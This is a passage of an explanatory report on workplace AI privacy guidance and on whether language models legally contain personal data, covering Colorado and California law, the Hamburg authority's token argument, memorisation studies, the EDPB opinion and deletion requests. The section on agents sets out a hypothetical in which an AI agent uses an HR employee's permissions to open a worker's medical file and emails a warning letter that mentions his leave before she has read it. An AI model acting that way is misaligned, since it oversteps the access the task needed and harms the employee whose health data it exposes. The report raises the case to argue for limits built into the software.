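Events in Colorado partly support his advice to spend less time on legislation. A privacy team that spent two years preparing for the 2024 act's assessments was working on duties that never applied, whereas knowing which managers use AI to judge staff will help it comply with the replacement. But his advice suits a large company with lawyers to spare, since in a small one the person he is advising may be the only one who reads legislation.

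He also worried that strict state limits on sensitive data would stop companies from collecting the data they need to detect discrimination. The EU has since moved closer to his view with its July 2026 amendment, which extends the legal basis for using some personal data to find bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier for an employer to check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, but it also means holding more of the data that would do the most harm if leaked.

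Anne Flanagan, FPF's vice-president for AI, raised a related problem in Protiviti's *AI and teen privacy panel discussion with Future of Privacy Forum leaders* (2024). She said companies were deploying the technology so fast that they had little time to learn what it meant for their customers and their data.

### Employees who hide their use

In late 2024 and early 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that most employees do not check AI's results. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, and 57 per cent said they had hidden their use and presented AI-generated work as their own.

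These are admissions, so the true figures may be higher. They also do not separate trivial breaches from serious ones, and someone who hides AI use has not broken a disclosure rule if the employer has none. Still, they count against the revision's approach. An employee who fears looking lazy or replaceable has a reason to stay silent, and a stricter duty to disclose gives her nothing in return. A company would probably learn more by making disclosure routine, with a standard line in its document templates, and by approving a tool good enough that staff do not want another.

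Quick approval matters for the same reason, but the revision sets no deadline for deciding on the new uses that employees are told to submit for review.

### Agents with an employee's permissions

Both versions of FPF's guidance assume that a person decides what to type into a prompt and then reads the answer. Those assumptions hold less well for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around an LLM, that break a goal into steps and use other software to carry them out. The IAPP described how an agent at work may combine customer records, transaction logs and staff directories, then change a record or send a message.

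Suppose the HR employee tells an agent to "prepare and send Novak's warning letter", typing only his surname. If the agent works with her permissions, it can open his attendance record and his medical file, because she can. It might mention his leave in the letter and email it before she reads it. The approved tool and its protective terms do not prevent this, since the data may never leave the company's approved systems. The rule still makes her responsible for the result, even though she can no longer check it before it is sent.

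Hahn and Alva would put the limits into the software. A company would restrict the tools an agent can call, the data it can retrieve and the movement of information between tasks. It would also decide when a person must confirm an action, and it should be able to reconstruct what the agent accessed and why. In Novak's case, the agent could have its own account, with access to attendance records but not medical files, and could save the letter as a draft. This would protect Novak even if the HR employee forgot her training. But someone must set and maintain those permissions for every kind of task, and an agent that stops for approval at each step saves little time.

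Companies deciding whether to adopt agents worry about this. Futurum Group's *Can Enterprise AI Agents Deliver Value Without Breaking Governance and Trust?* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026. In it, 55 per cent named reliability and false outputs as a top challenge, and 53 per cent named data privacy and security. The survey measured concern, so it doesn't show how often agents expose data.

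As early as February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's post *Minding Mindful Machines* warned that agents bring greater and sometimes novel privacy risks. In April, Berrick (2025) expanded the post into an issue brief of the same name, with practical considerations for companies that develop or deploy agents.

FPF does not appear to have updated its guidance for employees to reflect this work. In October 2025 it re-uploaded the document by Ezzell and her colleagues, still marked "updated June 2024", and its website still offered that version in July 2026. The document includes Colorado's abandoned assessment schedule in a footnote and has no rule about what an AI agent may open.

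## Training data and whether a model contains personal data, 2023 to 2026

On the April 2023 podcast, Polonetsky used his own name to explain a question FPF's staff were debating, whether a language model contains personal information. He cited a ChatGPT biography of him that gave the wrong college and law school, although the right ones were on Wikipedia and FPF's website. In Red Clover Advisors' transcript, he explains that the model probably has no entry for "Jules Polonetsky". It has the words "Jules", "Polonetsky" and "privacy", with scores for how likely they are to appear together. His name may be unique in the world, so those scores describe one man. With a name like John Green, the model may attach facts to a name that many people share.

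Polonetsky said he considered this "de facto personal information", but he thought the question was harder than it looked, and FPF was still working on it. He had also been reading OpenAI's reply to a European privacy consultant who had asked the company to delete his data. In it, OpenAI discussed whether it held personal information, whether it did so only incidentally, and what its legal basis was. Polonetsky tried to search for the consultant's name, could not, and concluded that OpenAI had deleted the consultant's data. His test could not show that, because a filter that blocks a name looks the same from outside as a model that never learned it.

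### Whether developers may collect the data

Whether a developer could lawfully collect the training text is a separate legal question from whether the model contains personal data. Unlawful training might produce a model that retains nothing about anyone, and a model might output home addresses even if the developer trained it lawfully.

The CCPA exempts publicly available information, meaning government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). In 2024, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried to remove scraped web data from the exemption. She dropped the change after trade associations argued that public information does not become private because software collected it, and that the change would violate the First Amendment.

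The exemption does not cover private conversations with a chatbot. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large American developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Some offer no way to opt out. By then, the FTC had made three companies delete AI systems trained on personal data, but it had brought no privacy case against a large LLM developer.

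The GDPR has no such exemption, but legitimate interest can be the legal basis for training. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree common positions, confirmed this in December 2024, as Varytimidou explains in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*.

Meta planned to train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, with legitimate interest as its legal basis. A German consumer organisation sought an emergency order to stop it, but a Cologne court ruled for Meta on 23 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, still thought the training should stop and expected the European Court of Justice to decide the issue. But he conceded in Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's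 highest court* that if even Meta can rely on legitimate interest, many other companies probably can too.

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The best-known argument that a trained model holds no personal data is *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which Fuchs's office, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, published in July 2024. The paper starts with how a model splits text into fragments called tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") is split into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in relation to the others. The model learns that in some contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does (which would make "Mühe", the German for effort), but according to the paper it does not store "Mia Müller" anywhere.

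The authority compared these fragments with data that the EU's top court has treated as personal, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or something belonging to them. The fragment "ller" does not, and in the authority's view neither does a number that records how it relates to "Mü".

Researchers had already made models repeat training text, including personal details. The authority answered that such attacks take expertise and money, and that the attacker needs the original training data to tell whether the output was copied from it or made up. Under EU case law, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and the authority thought these attacks might be both.

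If Hamburg was right, a company could keep an LLM on its own server without any data protection duties for the file itself. People could exercise their rights only over the system's inputs and outputs. A company that used a model would not be responsible for any unlawful training by the developer.

Hamburg's argument is weak where it moves from fragments to the whole model. A medical file relates to a patient even though no single letter in it does. Hamburg showed that pairs of fragments contain no information about Mia Müller, but it also needed to show this for billions of learned numbers in combination.

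### Rosenthal's answer: it depends on the user

David Rosenthal, a Swiss technology lawyer, made a similar objection within days in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), a post on the blog of his law firm, VISCHER. OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably gave Donald Trump's date of birth in reply to an ordinary question, without any attack, so Rosenthal concluded that the date must be in the model.

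He reads EU case law to mean that information is personal data only for people who are reasonably likely to be able to identify the person concerned, so he does not conclude that every model is personal data for everyone. An LLM reveals what it holds only in response to a prompt, so he compares the prompt to the key to a vault. He would ask who writes the prompts and sees the answers, and whether those people are likely to ask for personal data and recognise whom it concerns. He would then check whether the answer stays the same after changes to the prompt's wording or to the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the system picks each token.

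Trump's birthday passes this test, but that of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, passes only in part. GPT-4o gave it as 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at three temperature settings, so the model seemed to contain a month and year but not a specific day. When Rosenthal asked about "Maximilian Schrems", it gave 11 October with much more confidence.

The test, applied to Polonetsky's biography, would almost certainly show that the model contains a link between his name and privacy. If ChatGPT gave a different wrong college each time it wrote the biography, the college would be a guess, but the same wrong college every time would probably mean that the model contains a false fact about him. The biography ChatGPT writes is personal data either way, because readers know whom it describes.

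Rosenthal's approach works well for a company that uses an LLM to summarise its own documents, since nobody there is likely to ask for a stranger's birthday. It helps OpenAI much less, because the public will certainly ask ChatGPT about well-known people. It is hardest on private individuals, because a provider can assume that nobody will ask about them until someone does, and a person who complains must show both that users are likely to ask and that the model is not guessing.

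### How much models memorise

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, come closer to saying outright that a model contains personal data. They rely on memorisation, which means that a model retains training material in a form that can be extracted. They cite estimates that LLMs memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word, with more memorisation in larger models and for text that appears often. They reply to Hamburg that the format of data is legally irrelevant, since a photograph of someone is personal data even though the JPEG file contains only numbers. They also distinguish an LLM from a statistical report, because a user can type a person's name into an LLM and get new statements about them.

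Nolte and colleagues also ran a small experiment on GPT-J, an older open model. It completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". They then used an editing tool to change the answer to "Macron". The edited model completed the original prompt with "Macron" and answered an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower as before. But when they asked about the president in different words, it answered "Trump" again.

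Nolte and colleagues argue that if someone could extract personal data from a model by means they are reasonably likely to use, the whole model counts as personal data, and anyone who uploads, downloads or shares it needs a legal basis. Their experiment shows that a model can hold a fact about a person. It is weak evidence about private people, because it used a president's name, which appears very often in training text, and they report that repetition increases memorisation. They chose a famous name to avoid exposing anyone else.

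The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation, answered this kind of argument in 2026 in *LLMs Are Not Databases*. It cites a study that found 604 memorised passages in more than 600,000 outputs from GPT-2, or about 0.1 per cent. A later study of several open models recovered training text in 0.03 to 1.4 per cent of outputs. These figures are shares of the models' test outputs, so they are not directly comparable with the estimates of how much training data a model memorises. ICLE adds that a false statement about someone does not prove that the model stored anything. It argues that American privacy law generally penalises disclosure or misuse, and that the numbers in a model are neither.

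ICLE is right that most training text cannot be recovered and that a fact the model invents is poor evidence that it has stored data. But ICLE also reports that models disproportionately memorise predictable strings such as addresses and phone numbers, which are among the details people most want to keep private. If only 0.1 per cent of a trillion training tokens could be recovered, that would still be a billion tokens, though much of that would be software licences and other boilerplate.

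### California's AB 1008 and FPF's letter

Under the June 2024 version of Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1008, personal information could exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks", the numbers a model learns in training. She argued that an LLM is a form of compression, like a .zip file, so if a business compressed personal information into a model and gave it to a buyer, the CCPA should apply as if the business had sent the information in a spreadsheet. The trade associations replied that weights contain no personal data and that companies could not carry out access or deletion requests on them. Bauer-Kahan changed the wording to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

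Staff at the California Privacy Protection Agency, which helps enforce the CCPA, supported the bill. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) told the agency's board that the bill only restated existing law, under which personal information in an AI system is still personal information and people can ask to see, correct or delete it. As evidence of the risk, she cited researchers who had got ChatGPT's model to output the names and email addresses of New York Times reporters.

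The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 September, after the legislature passed the bill. Jordan Francis and Beth Do, rather than Polonetsky, signed the letter. They summarised Hamburg's argument at length but wrote that FPF "does not endorse or disclaim" it. They noted that Hamburg and Bauer-Kahan could both be right on the facts, since a model may reproduce some personal information even if nobody can reconstruct its whole training set. They urged California's regulators to confer with their counterparts in other states and abroad if the bill became law, but did not ask Newsom to veto it.

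Francis and Do's best point is that the bill did not define "systems". A model is only one part of a chatbot, which may also have filters and web search. A chatbot that finds someone's address online can output personal information even if its model retained none, so the bill's wording could cover the chatbot without settling whether the model contains personal information.

Their warning that deletion duties for models could discourage AI development in California is less convincing. They offer no evidence for it, and the CCPA protects Californians wherever a developer is based, so moving a laboratory to Texas would do little to avoid those duties. Several of FPF's corporate supporters build such models, but the letter states that it does not necessarily reflect supporters' views. On the central question, it is more neutral than Polonetsky was in 2023.

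Newsom signed AB 1008 on 28 September 2024. Francis, Do and Gray later examined how legislative staff expected companies to comply with deletion requests in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*. The staff listed filtering, leaving the person out of the training data, further training and direct changes to the model. These methods were meant to keep personal information out of the model's answers. Francis and colleagues took this to suggest that the law does not necessarily treat the model itself as containing personal information, but they left that question to California's attorney general and privacy agency.

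In its 2026 brief, ICLE argues that California law does not expressly treat model weights as personal information. That is correct, because Bauer-Kahan removed the phrase, but the replacement wording gives Californians a reasonable argument for deletion. ICLE adds that the privacy agency's newer rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits do not assume that a model stores personal data.

### The EDPB's opinion and Hamburg's reported change of mind

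The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could either extract personal data from it or obtain personal data through queries. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* calls this a high bar.

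National authorities must apply the test case by case. The IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* counts 16 uses of that phrase in the opinion and 161 uses of "may" or "might", so authorities in different countries could well reach different answers about similar models. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities may fine the developer, erase some or all of the dataset or order the model to be retrained, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*.

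Five months later, the Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its view that LLMs are not personal data. *AI hot mess*, by Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, reports that it did so on 22 May 2025, when the Cologne court heard it in the Meta case. The report is plausible, since the EDPB had already taken a different line, but it rests on the accounts of two people who attended, one on the plaintiff's side and one an independent observer. The court's minutes record that the authority made a statement but not what it said.

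Five days after the hearing, the authority also dropped its plan for an urgent order against Meta. Fuchs said that a halt in Germany alone was not a suitable way to settle differences across Europe (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg data watchdog says*).

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. One would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI. Another would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no realistic means of identifying the person. This definition would be closer to Rosenthal's reading.

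### One deletion request

Suppose Clara Reyes, who lives in Sacramento, asked a chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord. She gave her name and mentioned her epilepsy, and the provider trained its next model on the conversation. She now asks the provider to delete her data. The CCPA's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person, so it covers this conversation. It would not normally cover a newspaper article about her that the provider had scraped, whereas the GDPR could cover both.

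However the law applies to models, the provider should delete the conversation from its stored chats and from any training set in which she is still identifiable. This keeps the conversation out of future models, though the current model has already been trained on it.

Under Hamburg's 2024 view, the provider would have little else to do. If the chatbot told people about her epilepsy, the provider would have to stop it, probably by output suppression, a filter that blocks certain information without changing the model. The filter has to recognise her, so, as Francis and colleagues point out, the provider must keep personal information to go on suppressing it. Her deletion request would therefore keep the name "Clara Reyes" on a list. The filter might also block answers about other women with the same name. If the provider had released the model for download, other people's copies would run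 without the filter.

Under Rosenthal's approach, the provider would ask the model about her several times, varying the wording and the temperature. One conversation among trillions of tokens would probably not produce a consistent answer, in which case the model would not contain her data. If the model repeatedly answered "epilepsy" and users were likely to ask about her, it would contain her data. Even then, a clinic that used the same model only to summarise referral letters would have no obligations to her.

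If the law treats her epilepsy as being in the model, a filter may not be enough, because it leaves the data there. The provider could try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer reflects her conversation. The GPT-J experiment shows how this can fail. The model might stop answering "What illness does Clara Reyes have?" but still reveal her epilepsy when asked why she does not drive.

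Unlearning one person's data may also make everyone else's easier to extract, according to Pesch's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner. She considers unlearning laborious but not impossible, and accepts that a filter may be adequate in some cases.

Retraining from scratch without the conversation would reliably remove it. But Nolte and colleagues note that the energy alone can cost several million dollars, so no provider will do this for one request. Since providers regularly train new models anyway, a sensible provider would clean its training sets at once, filter the current model's answers, and take Reyes off the filter list when it retires that model. This might still be too slow on a strict reading of the GDPR, but it would give her most of the protection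 she wants at a cost the provider could afford.
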